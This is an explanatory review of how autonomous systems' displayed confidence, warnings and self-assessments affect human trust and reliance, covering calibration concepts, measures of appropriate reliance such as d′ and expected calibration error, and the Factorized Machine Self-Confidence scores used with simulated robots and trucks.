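# Displayed assurances from autonomous systems: when they match user trust to performance and when they erode it

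## What is an assurance, and when does trust match performance?

People who use autonomous systems such as robots, autopilots and AI assistants have to decide how far to depend on them, usually without being able to see how the systems decide what to do. Designers try to help by having a system display information about itself, such as a confidence figure, a warning, an explanation of a choice or a statement of its limits. Some engineers call these signals assurances. Most of the research on them comes from robotics, machine learning and human factors (the study of how people work with machines). Its main question is whether assurances bring people's trust into line with how well a system performs.

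In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) teamed 155 people recruited online with simulated ground robots that had to cross a grid-shaped map, most of it dark at the start. Hitting a crater ended the task at once. Debris knocked the robot into a neighbouring square if it was driving itself. Participants could let the robot drive, steer it by hand, or abort, and could switch between the two driving modes at any time. On some tasks, a line above the map showed the robot's computed estimate of its own prospects, on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good" confidence. Participants lost five bonus points for a failed task, three for an abort, and a tenth of a point for each manual move.

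Teams failed significantly less often with this line on the screen than without it, but aborts rose, so some of the improvement probably came from people giving up on hard maps. Participants steered more themselves when the label was bad and left more to the robot when it was good. However, their ratings of trust in the robot rose only slightly, and the rise was not statistically significant. The questionnaire could detect differences in trust, because participants whose robot drove well rated their trust about one standard deviation higher than participants whose robot chose many of its moves at random. Some participants saw labels that the experimenters had drawn at random, and people tended to follow the label whether or not it was accurate.

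The display changed people's behavior and improved the results, but it had little effect on their average trust. Whether this is a success depends on what an assurance is meant to do.

### Assurances and the trust cycle

Israelsen and Ahmed (2019), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, define an assurance as any property or behaviour of an artificially intelligent agent that can increase or decrease a user's trust. This is broader than the ordinary English sense of putting someone's mind at rest, since it includes labels of both "very good" and "very bad" confidence.

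The definition is also very broad because it depends only on effect, not intention. A wheeled robot with old tyres, or with a large tool bolted to its front, may look unsafe, so a user may trust it less whatever its display shows. Israelsen and Ahmed call such side-effects of other design decisions implicit assurances, and they warn that these can mask the assurances a designer intended. Their survey covers only intended assurances.

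Israelsen and Ahmed also set aside work on formal verification, where "assurance" means structured evidence that a system meets the specifications its designers fixed in advance. A certifying authority reads that evidence; the person at the controls normally does not, and often would understand little of it. Israelsen and Ahmed call this "hard" assurance and use "soft" assurance for anything meant to affect a user's trust and behaviour. But a formal method can also produce something a layperson can use, as in work they describe by Raman and colleagues on a robot that takes instructions in structured everyday language. If the instructions are consistent, software builds a controller that provably carries them out; if not, the user gets an explanation of which instructions conflict.

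Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* that users need help judging the competence of autonomous systems because these systems succeed and fail in distinctly non-human ways. Someone who watches a colleague do one difficult thing well can guess what else that colleague can do, but the same guess about a machine is unreliable, and most machines have no built-in way to correct it.

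Israelsen and Ahmed place assurances in a loop that they call the trust cycle. Their running example is an unmanned vehicle leading a small convoy through a road network while a hostile pursuer looks for it. Ground sensors cover only parts of the network and sometimes give false alarms, and a human supervisor watches remotely. The supervisor sees an assurance, for instance the estimated probability of escape, and it shifts the supervisor's trust in the vehicle. That trust influences what Israelsen and Ahmed call trust-related behaviours, such as approving the planned route, rejecting it, or correcting the vehicle's estimate of where the pursuer is. The vehicle then acts, and its actions and further displays affect the supervisor's trust again. The model leaves out any trust the machine might have in the supervisor.

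They draw seven classes of designed assurance from the literature and order them by how much the system's core function depends on each. An assurance is integral if removing it would badly damage the system's ability to do its job, and supplemental if removing it would not affect performance. The table runs from integral to supplemental, with their convoy example for each class.

| Class | What it looks like for the convoy vehicle |
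|---|---|
| Value alignment | The vehicle has learned its driving policy under safety constraints, and the supervisor sees it handle dangerous spots with more care than older models did |
| Interpretable models and processes | A decision tree picks the moves, and the supervisor can look up the branch behind an unexpected turn |
| Human-like behaviour | The vehicle makes a visible start towards a road it cannot take before turning into another |
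| User interaction | The supervisor answers the vehicle's queries and supplies sightings of the pursuer |
| Self-assessment | Before departure, a display shows high confidence in the route planner on this unfamiliar network |
| Information visualization | A panel shows how uncertainty in the sensors would affect the mission |
| User assessment | The speedometer reads high while the vehicle stands still, and a trained supervisor concludes that its wheels are spinning |

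Confidence figures and after-the-fact explanations both fall under self-assessment, towards the supplemental end. Supplemental assurances are attractive because a team can add them late in a project, but their effect depends on how a particular person reads them. Integral assurances work largely by changing what the system does. Israelsen and Ahmed caution designers against expecting supplemental assurances to influence behaviour as dependably as integral ones. This seems right, since a supervisor who overlooks a panel about dangerous roads is still protected if the vehicle avoids those roads.

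### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

The most common definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on people and automated machinery. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The definition is still used, for example in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, which applies it to people who supervise autonomous systems remotely. Reliance is the behavior that follows, such as delegating the task, accepting the advice, or leaving the autopilot on.

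Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so other factors can affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload can also increase reliance. Lee and See report experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which people who had other tasks to do alongside a highly reliable automated system missed its failures. In an earlier experiment, where monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures.

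The user's confidence in their own skill matters as much. Operators with little trust in a system and high confidence in themselves tend to choose manual control, while those with low self-confidence tend to choose the automatic controller. Kantowitz and colleagues found that a car navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. Self-confidence can also be mistaken. In a study by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, which Lee and See also review, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated aid that reproduced their own behaviour and so performed exactly as well as they did.

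These influences may explain why people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the studies that measured both attitude and behaviour and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low. This correlation compares different people, so one person's reliance could still rise and fall with their own trust. Lee and Moray, in work that Lee and See summarise, modelled how operators of a simulated plant responded to faults over time, and their equation accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variance in the overall patterns of reliance.

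Israelsen and Ahmed favour aiming assurances at users' behaviour rather than their trust. They cite a study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise the trust people reported, but their behaviour did not change to match. Behaviour is also observable, and it causes or prevents accidents. However, it depends on more than trust. For example, a pilot may leave the autopilot on because both hands are full, which shows very little about whether the pilot trusts it.

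Distrust can also sustain itself. An operator who distrusts an automatic pump controller will run the pump by hand, so they don't see how the controller would have performed. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust often fails to recover fully after a faulty system improves. It is also a reason to display assurances, since a confidence label shown before the task gives the user some evidence without requiring them to rely on the system first.

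### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, gave the field its terms for how reliance goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Abuse occurs when designers automate a function, or managers install the automation, without due regard for its effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain.

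Lee and See illustrate the first two with real cases. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take over as it flew them into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. By contrast, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the automation's potential benefit.

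According to Parasuraman and Riley, disuse commonly starts with false alarms, which often arise because designers overlook how rare the dangerous condition is. A warning is also an assurance, and users can learn to disregard even a technically good one. Suppose an alarm catches 99 percent of faults and goes off wrongly in only 1 percent of normal cases. If one case in ten thousand is a real fault, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore that alarm is responding sensibly to experience, but will also ignore it when the fault is real.

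Israelsen and Ahmed apply the terms misuse, disuse and abuse to AI systems and propose that assurances should steer users away from all three. This is straightforward for misuse and disuse, but it is harder to see how a display could prevent abuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, because the operator reading the display did not decide to install the system.

A single bad outcome isn't enough to diagnose misuse. Monitoring takes attention, and Lee and See cite Moray's argument that a person who checks a reliable system only occasionally may be striking the best balance between the effort of monitoring and the chance of a failure. That person will still sometimes miss a failure. To judge whether they relied on the system too much, we need to know how well it performs in that kind of situation and what they could have done instead.

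### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See's account of appropriate trust starts from a plot with the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust in it on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. Points above the diagonal are overtrust, which tends to lead to misuse. Points below it, which Lee and See call distrust and others call undertrust, tend to lead to disuse. "Undertrust" is the safer word because Israelsen and Ahmed cite work that treats distrust as a separate state of wariness and fear, not just a shortage of trust. Calibration is how closely trust corresponds to capability, or how near the person's point is to the diagonal.

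The officers of the *Royal Majesty* presumably began near the top right corner of the plot, with a capable system and high trust. When the system malfunctioned, its capability collapsed but their trust did not change, so their point moved left and ended far above the line. The paper-mill operators belong at the lower right, with capable controllers and little trust. To bring each group back to the line, an assurance has to lower the officers' trust and raise the mill operators' trust.

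The diagonal is schematic because trust and capability have no common unit, so its position depends on how one measures each. Real trust does not follow a straight line either. It tends to reflect the worst behaviour a system has shown, and some studies find that it drops steeply once reliability falls below a certain level, with estimates of that level ranging from 60 to 90 percent. A small unpredictable error can reduce trust more than a large constant one, which users can learn to work around.

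Calibration alone would miss an important kind of failure. A robot might get through nine in ten clear maps but only three in ten of those with debris. If the two kinds are equally common, a user who expects it to succeed six times in ten on every map is right on average, but trusts it too little on clear maps and too much on those with debris. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Poor resolution appears on their plot as a wide range of capability corresponding to a narrow range of trust.

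If this user succeeds on 70 percent of maps when steering by hand, regardless of debris, she will always steer, and her success rate will be 70 percent. With a display that told the two kinds of map apart, she would leave the clear maps to the robot, steer on the others herself, and succeed 80 percent of the time. Her trust in the robot would rise on half the maps and fall on the other half, leaving its average unchanged.

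In the experiment by Conlon and colleagues, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after a block of four tasks, so a display that raised trust on some maps and lowered it on others could easily have left the score unchanged. The researchers offer a different explanation: the questions were about performance, so participants may have thought only of the robot's driving and not of its ability to judge itself. The published results do not show which explanation is right.

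Specificity, the last part of Lee and See's account, concerns what a person's trust attaches to. Trust has high functional specificity when it distinguishes between a system's parts and modes, so that a driver might trust a car's lane-keeping but doubt its braking. It has high temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability from moment to moment. People distinguish between functions reasonably well when they get the right information. In simulated process plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. People are worse at tracking changes over time, because trust has inertia. The largest drop comes immediately after a fault, but further effects follow, and recovery takes time. A user whose trust lags will keep relying on a system for a while after its performance stops justifying that trust.

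Both kinds of specificity matter because capability always depends on the task and conditions as well as the machine. Israelsen and colleagues give the example of an autonomous delivery truck that is competent over 80 kilometres, with a 200-kilogram load, at no more than 50 kilometres an hour, and with roadside sensors working between 0 and 30 degrees. On a hotter day, the same truck with the same software can't be assumed to be as competent, so a general impression that it is good gives a dispatcher little help in judging today's run.

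### What this asks of a designer

Lee and See's first recommendation is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Suppose the designers in the robot example add a display that raises the user's trust on every map, so that she now expects the robot to succeed eight times in ten. That is more than her own seven, so she hands over every time. Her success rate falls from 70 percent to the robot's average of 60, even though a survey would show a clear gain in trust. The display that helped her had to lower her trust on every map with debris.

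It is also fairly easy to raise trust without improving the system or its advice. Among the studies Lee and See review, one found that a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy. Another found that more realistic imagery increased people's trust in, and reliance on, a system that pointed out possible targets. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures.

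A rise in trust can be the right result if users initially trusted the machine less than its performance warranted. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* reports two rounds of experiments in which a machine displayed confidence scores that tracked its accuracy. Trust in the machine grew by about 34 percent in one round and 52 percent in the other, but it would have grown just as much if the scores had been inflated and unrelated to accuracy, as long as participants believed them. The better evidence that the display worked is that, in both rounds, participants relied on the machine less often when it was wrong and rejected it less often when it was right.

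## How can one tell whether a display has improved trust?

Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 tasks right, and its user, working alone, would get 70 percent of any set of them right. If she always follows the system, she gets 80 right. A "highly reliable" badge may make her feel better about the system, but it changes nothing else, because she was already following it every time.

Suppose a warning on 30 of the tasks replaces the badge, and she does those 30 herself. If the warning appears on 15 of the 20 tasks the system would get wrong, the other 70 tasks contain five errors. The system gets 65 of those 70 right and she gets 21 of her 30 right, for a total of 86. If the warning appears on 30 tasks at random, the system gets 56 of the remaining 70 right and she still gets 21, for a total of 77.

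| Display | Tasks left to the system | Right outputs followed (of 80) | Wrong outputs followed (of 20) | Correct answers in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Highly reliable" badge | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Warning that catches 15 errors | 70 | 65 | 5 | 86 |
| Warning on random tasks | 70 | 56 | 14 | 77 |

Both warnings reduce her reliance to 70 percent, but she gets six more answers right with one and three fewer with the other. A researcher who recorded only how often she used the system could not tell which warning helped.

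### Trust ratings and simple counts of reliance

Trust questionnaires measure the attitude itself. Participants rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI", often on a seven-point scale, and the researcher averages the answers. The average shows whether trust rose or fell, but not whether the system's performance justified the change or which outputs people trusted. The user in the example might rate the system higher after the useful warning because it flags its weak spots, or lower because she now knows it has them, but neither rating would reveal the six extra correct answers.

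Ratings also predict behaviour only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. Stated reliance therefore accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour.

Trust ratings and decisions to take over control can respond to different things. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) showed 42 students videos of a simulated automated car. The car handled the first ten situations either all successfully or all badly, and then succeeded in about 95, 80 or 70 percent of the next twenty. Trust ratings followed the car's success rate in those twenty videos, while decisions about taking the wheel reflected the first ten and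 did not differ significantly with the later success rate. However, participants made the takeover decision before they saw how the car performed and gave the rating afterwards, so a series with more crashes would produce lower ratings even if nobody had learned to expect them.

When a system gives advice, the simplest behavioural measure is the agreement fraction, the share of all decisions that match the system's. But this also counts decisions where the user would have given the same answer anyway, and so did not rely on the system. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed over 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on matters ranging from skin cancer to fake videos. People's own judgement conflicted with the AI's in only about a third of cases. In the other two thirds, agreement is very little evidence of reliance.

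The switch fraction excludes coincidental agreement. Participants answer, see the system's advice, then answer again. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the fraction as the number of times people changed to the system's answer, divided by the number of times they had first disagreed with it. It doesn't measure whether they were right to change. The term also isn't standard. Ayoub and colleagues divided the number of all changes of mind by the total number of scenarios, and interpreted a high value as rejection of the car.

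A measure that needs a first answer also restricts what researchers can study. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that in many real settings nobody makes an independent decision before the AI's advice arrives, and that people who do commit to an answer may cling to it. A robot or a car may not give separate pieces of advice. Researchers can instead record the share of control, meaning how much of the driving the user leaves to the automation, as Conlon and colleagues did with simulated robots. This measure tracks reliance from moment to moment, but it gives both warnings in the example the same score.

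Final accuracy would separate the two warnings. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, and final accuracy was the most common measure, reported in 16 of them. But accuracy can rise without any improvement in judgement. If a system outperforms its user, and she cannot tell its right outputs from its wrong ones, anything that makes her follow it more often will raise her score. A user who had been overriding the system on 30 random tasks would go from 77 to 80 correct if the badge persuaded her to stop. That is a real gain, but the badge would have had the same effect on her when the system was wrong.

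### Counting right and wrong advice separately

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a measure with two sides. It also uses a first answer, then advice, then a final answer, but it keeps two counts:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases where the user was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share of these in which she switched to the advice.
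- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases where the user was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these in which she kept her own answer.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a user who scored 1 on both would be relying on the system perfectly. Schemmer and colleagues exclude every case in which the user's first answer matches the system's advice, because nobody can tell which one the user relied on.

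The researchers tested the measure on about 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong on half. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and another also saw the words that had influenced it, highlighted in the review. The highlighting raised acceptance of correct advice from 29.59 to 38.87 percent, a difference right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Rejection of wrong advice barely changed (71.87 against 69.45 percent). Average trust also barely changed (4.45 against 4.40 out of 7), so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the increase in acceptance of correct advice.

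The two numbers are most informative together. People in the first group rejected 72 percent of the wrong advice, which Schemmer and colleagues take as a sign that they could recognise it. But they accepted the other 28 percent, almost the same as the 30 percent of right advice they accepted, so it seems more likely that they usually kept their first answer whatever the advice was. Berger and colleagues found a wider gap across their ten datasets, with people adopting 34 percent of the right advice that contradicted them and 20 percent of the wrong advice.

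A single combined score can hide whether people got better at accepting right advice, rejecting wrong advice, or both. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people did not get better at overriding wrong advice, which they did 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them. Acceptance of right advice and rejection of wrong advice can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that example-based explanations increased acceptance of right advice compared with feature-based explanations, but reduced rejection of wrong advice compared with no explanation.

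Researchers disagree on which cases to count when measuring reliance. Suppose a user's first answer is wrong, the advice is also wrong, and the user's final answer is still wrong. Raees and Papangelis note that this is overreliance under an older approach based only on the advice and the final answer, but that Schemmer and colleagues exclude it. Ten of the 22 experiments used the older approach and ten used Schemmer's, so two studies that both report on "appropriate reliance" may have measured different things.

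### Calibration and discrimination as numbers

Expected calibration error measures how far stated confidence, or a user's belief, departs from how often the system is right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, apply it to users:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_{AI}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}_{human}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the total number of trials, which the researcher sorts into *M* bins by the confidence the system displayed. *B<sub>m</sub>* is the set of trials in bin *m*, and |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number of trials in that set. acc<sub>AI</sub>(*B<sub>m</sub>*) is the share of those trials on which the system was right, and acc<sub>human</sub>(*B<sub>m</sub>*) is the share on which users judged it to be right. To test the display instead of the user, the researcher replaces acc<sub>human</sub> with the average confidence displayed in the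 bin, and in either case a perfect score is zero.

This measure captures calibration but not discrimination. A display that reads "80 percent" on all 100 tasks in the example has zero error but doesn't help the user decide which outputs to check. A display that reads 93 percent on the 70 tasks without a warning and 50 percent on the 30 with one also has an error close to zero, and gets her to 86.

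The formula can be misleading when applied to yes-or-no judgements. A user who sees the useful warning, and judges outputs wrong when it appears and right when it doesn't, has an error of 0.20. A user who sees only the badge and judges every output right has the same error. Asking people for a percentage would avoid this problem, because they could then express a belief between yes and no.

The measure d′ (pronounced "d prime") captures discrimination. It comes from signal detection theory, which models a person who forms an impression of each case and responds when the impression is strong enough:

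$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

The hit rate, *H*, is the share of the system's correct outputs that the user accepts, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of its wrong outputs that the user accepts. Φ<sup>−1</sup>, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes d′ as the distance between two distributions of evidence, in units of their spread. Here, the two distributions are the user's impressions of correct outputs and of wrong outputs.

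With the useful warning, *H* is 65/80 and *F* is 5/20, so d′ is about 1.56. With the random warning, both rates are 0.70 and d′ is zero. For the user who follows everything, both rates are 1 and d′ is undefined because Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a standard correction, which adds one half to each count of acceptances and one to each total. The correction gives this user a d′ of about 0.5 despite their not distinguishing correct outputs from errors, so small values need careful interpretation when a system makes few errors.

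A companion figure, the criterion, describes how readily the user accepts outputs in general:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\bigr]$$

With *H* and *F* defined as above, a negative *c* means she accepts readily. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes overreliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes. On this view, the right amount of reliance depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, so a nurse checking drug doses should accept less readily than someone checking film recommendations, even if their systems are equally accurate.

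### How much reliance is too much?

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several tests for excessive reliance, one of which is whether people accept a system's suggestions more often than the system is right. The user who follows all 100 outputs fails this test, because she accepts 100 percent of the suggestions and the system is right only 80 percent of the time. But without a warning she cannot pick out the errors, so following every output is the best she can do.

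Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid this problem by comparing people with an ideal user who has the same information. They split the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. If the useful warning is on the screen, a user who ignores it and follows the system on every task gets 80 answers right instead of 86, and all six lost answers are reliance loss. A user who overrides the system on 30 tasks at random gets 77 right. She relies on the system exactly as often as the ideal user, so all nine lost answers are discrimination loss.

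Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did rely on it more than the ideal user would, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. The size of that loss depends on how well an ideal user could have done, which is hard to estimate from limited data. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate, however. If they are right, a display that only lowered people's general trust would have recovered very little of the lost performance.

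### Should a display aim at attitudes or behaviour?

Israelsen and Ahmed prefer to calibrate behaviour, partly because people rate their own trust inconsistently and may behave the same way despite feeling different levels of trust. Lee and See proposed calibrating trust itself. The argument for this is that the reasons behind behaviour matter when conditions change. A user may follow a system at the right times only because she is too busy to do otherwise, and could misjudge when to follow it once she is less busy.

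Behaviour seems the better test of whether a display helped, provided that researchers count responses to right and wrong outputs separately. But behaviour cannot show that trust was the cause, so researchers who claim to have improved trust also need to measure users' attitudes. Many studies do not separate attitudes from behaviour. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, observe that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are distinct concepts, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way. For example, researchers have used the number of times a user follows an AI's predictions to measure both. Such results cannot show whether attitudes or behaviour make the better target.

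Benk and Sokol also question how far any of this applies outside well-defined problems. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, with a storm coming, who asks an AI tool for advice. It correctly recommends the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and is hurt. The hiker relied on the tool appropriately if the only question was which path was shorter. Both sides of Schemmer's measure, expected calibration error and d′ all need a known correct answer like this. There is one when a robot either crosses the map or falls into a crater, but not for the hiker's real problem, which included whether to wait or turn back.

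## How does a system estimate its own reliability?

The useful warning in the earlier example appeared on 15 of the 20 tasks the system would get wrong. To give such a warning, a system must estimate its chance of success before anyone knows the result, and the assurance can be no better than that estimate. A robot that plans its route can simulate the journey many times and record how often it succeeds. A language model has no such simulator for a factual question, so its estimate has to come from the probabilities it computes while writing, the certainty expressed in its output, or how often it produces the same answer to a repeated question.

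### Planning with a Markov decision process

Many planning robots represent their task as a Markov decision process, a model of making choices when actions have uncertain results. The model lists the situations the robot can be in (states), the actions open to it, the probability that each action will lead from one state to another, and a number (the reward) for each step. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and a solver is an algorithm that searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

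In the crater-and-debris experiment by Conlon and colleagues, the states were the squares of the map, the actions were moves up, down, left and right, and the uncertainty came from debris. Each move subtracted one point, reaching the goal added 100, and falling into a crater subtracted 100.

Israelsen and colleagues give several reasons not to simply display the expected total reward, which a solver already computes. It is an average, so it does not show how widely the results vary or how bad the worst ones are. The numbers are also partly arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged, so a supervisor who reads "expected reward: 40" cannot tell whether that is good.

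Their alternative, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, divides the system's confidence into five factors:

- **Outcome assessment:** if the system follows its policy, will the results meet the user's standard, and by how much?
- **Solver quality:** how good is the policy compared with one from a solver the designers trust?
- **Model quality:** do events in the world match what the system's model predicts?
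- **Alignment quality:** does the task the system is solving match what the user wanted?
- **Past experience:** how have this system and similar ones done on related tasks?

### From simulated runs to a verbal label

Outcome assessment produced the labels that participants saw in the robot experiment. For each map, the robot's software simulated 100 runs under its policy and recorded the total reward from each. It then compared these totals with a threshold, *z\**, the lowest total the user would accept. For *N* runs with totals *z<sub>i</sub>*, the comparison uses two averages:

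$$\mathrm{UPM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(z_i - z^*,\,0) \qquad \mathrm{LPM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(z^* - z_i,\,0)$$

The upper partial moment (UPM) is the average amount by which runs beat the threshold, with runs below it counting as zero. The lower partial moment (LPM) is the average shortfall, with runs above the threshold counting as zero. The ratio UPM/LPM can be anything from zero to infinity, so a logistic function squashes it onto a scale from −1 to +1:

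$$I_O = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-\ln(\mathrm{UPM}/\mathrm{LPM})}} - 1 = \frac{\mathrm{UPM} - \mathrm{LPM}}{\mathrm{UPM} + \mathrm{LPM}}$$

In the version that Israelsen and colleagues give, the score is +1 if every run beats the threshold, −1 if every run falls short, and 0 if the gains and shortfalls balance. Conlon and colleagues print a slightly different formula that, taken literally, could never give a negative score with their threshold of zero.

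Suppose the robot reaches the goal in six of ten simulated runs, taking 35 moves each time, and falls into a crater after 15 moves in the other four. Each success is worth 65 points and each crash −115. With a threshold of zero, the UPM is 6 × 65 / 10 = 39 and the LPM is 4 × 115 / 10 = 46. The score is (39 − 46) / (39 + 46), or about −0.08.

The last step turns the score into words. Conlon and colleagues used "very bad" for scores below −0.75, "bad" from −0.75 to −0.25, "fair" up to 0.25, "good" up to 0.75, and "very good" above that. The table shows these labels for robots with different success rates but the same rewards per run.

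| Successful runs out of ten | UPM | LPM | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.5 | 57.5 | −0.28 | bad |
| 6 | 39 | 46 | −0.08 | fair |
| 8 | 52 | 23 | 0.39 | good |
| 9 | 58.5 | 11.5 | 0.67 | good |
| 10 | 65 | 0 | 1.00 | very good |

The score is not a probability of success. Conlon and colleagues describe "fair" as an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of the user's expectations, but here a robot that succeeds half the time is rated "bad" because a crash loses more points than a success earns. That may be a sensible warning when robots are expensive, but someone who reads the label as the chance of success would expect too little of this robot.

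The label also depends heavily on the threshold. If the user requires a total of at least 50, each success exceeds the threshold by only 15 points and each crash falls short by 165. The robot that succeeds six times in ten then scores −0.76, and its label drops from "fair" to "very bad" even though the robot and the map are the same. Conlon and colleagues fixed the threshold at zero for everyone, but in practice they would expect users to choose it, and users would need to understand the reward scale to choose sensibly.

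A simpler version of the score counts the runs above and below the threshold and ignores the margins. It would give 0 to a robot that succeeds half the time. Israelsen and colleagues generally prefer to include the margins, since narrowly missing a target differs from missing it badly, but they consider the simpler version well suited to tasks that either succeed or fail. It seems the better choice for a user who only wants to know whether the robot will arrive.

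### Solver quality and the unfinished factors

Outcome assessment can mislead when the policy is poor. Israelsen and colleagues show this with a simulated delivery truck that has to reach its destination without meeting a motorcycle gang. On a road network with several escape routes, the best policy earned a clearly positive score. When the solver stopped before finishing a policy, every simulated run lost points and the score fell to −1. That forecast was correct for the unfinished policy, but a supervisor might conclude that the delivery was hopeless when the solver only needed more computing time.

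Solver quality is meant to separate these two cases. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, compare it to an athlete's ability rather than the athlete's chance of winning a particular game. A strong player may be too many points behind to win, and a weak player may misjudge the chances altogether.

The ideal comparison would be with the best possible policy, but a system that could compute that policy would simply use it. The researchers instead choose a trusted solver, usually one that needs more time or memory than the robot has in the field. Before deployment, they run it on many practice tasks and train a second model, called a surrogate, to predict its rewards from features of the task, such as the number of intersections. In the truck example, the surrogate was a pair of neural networks trained on 341 randomly generated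 road networks. When a new task arrives, the system simulates its own solver's rewards and compares them with the surrogate's prediction for the trusted one:

$$q = \operatorname{sgn}(\mu_c - \mu_t)\,\sqrt{\frac{|\mu_c - \mu_t|}{r_H - r_L}}\;H$$

Here *μ<sub>c</sub>* is the mean reward of the robot's own solver (the candidate) and *μ<sub>t</sub>* is the predicted mean for the trusted one. The sign function, sgn, makes *q* negative when the candidate does worse. *H*, the Hellinger distance, measures how far apart the two reward distributions are, from 0 if identical to 1 if they do not overlap. The fraction divides the difference in means by the range of rewards seen across the practice tasks, from *r<sub>L</sub>* to *r<sub>H</sub>*, so that a tiny difference does not produce a large *q*. Two solvers that reliably earn 1 and 2 points have an *H* close to 1, but if rewards on other tasks run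 from −1,000 to 1,000, *q* is only about 0.02. Another logistic function then maps *q* to a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means the two solvers are equally good.

In one test, Israelsen and colleagues varied how many moves ahead the truck's solver looked. On a network of 13 intersections, solvers that looked six to ten moves ahead did about as well as the trusted solver. On a network of 45 intersections, solvers that looked seven or ten moves ahead did far worse than a trusted solver that looked 25 ahead. But one that looked a single move ahead scored 0.83, better than those that looked 4 to 19 ahead, so more computation did not always produce a better policy. The researchers suggest that moderate foresight made the truck hesitate to avoid the gang, and it lost points for every step it delayed. The score is only as informative as the trusted solver used as the reference, because a solver that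 matches a poor reference also scores 1.

Only two factors, outcome assessment and solver quality, have fully developed measures. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) note in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* that both measures assume the other three factors are ideal. Even so, people supervising a simulated truck made better decisions when they saw either score. Model quality has partial measures, such as a surprise index, which indicates how improbable the observed events are under the system's model. A robot can't use this index before its first trip on a new network because it has no observations to compare with the model.

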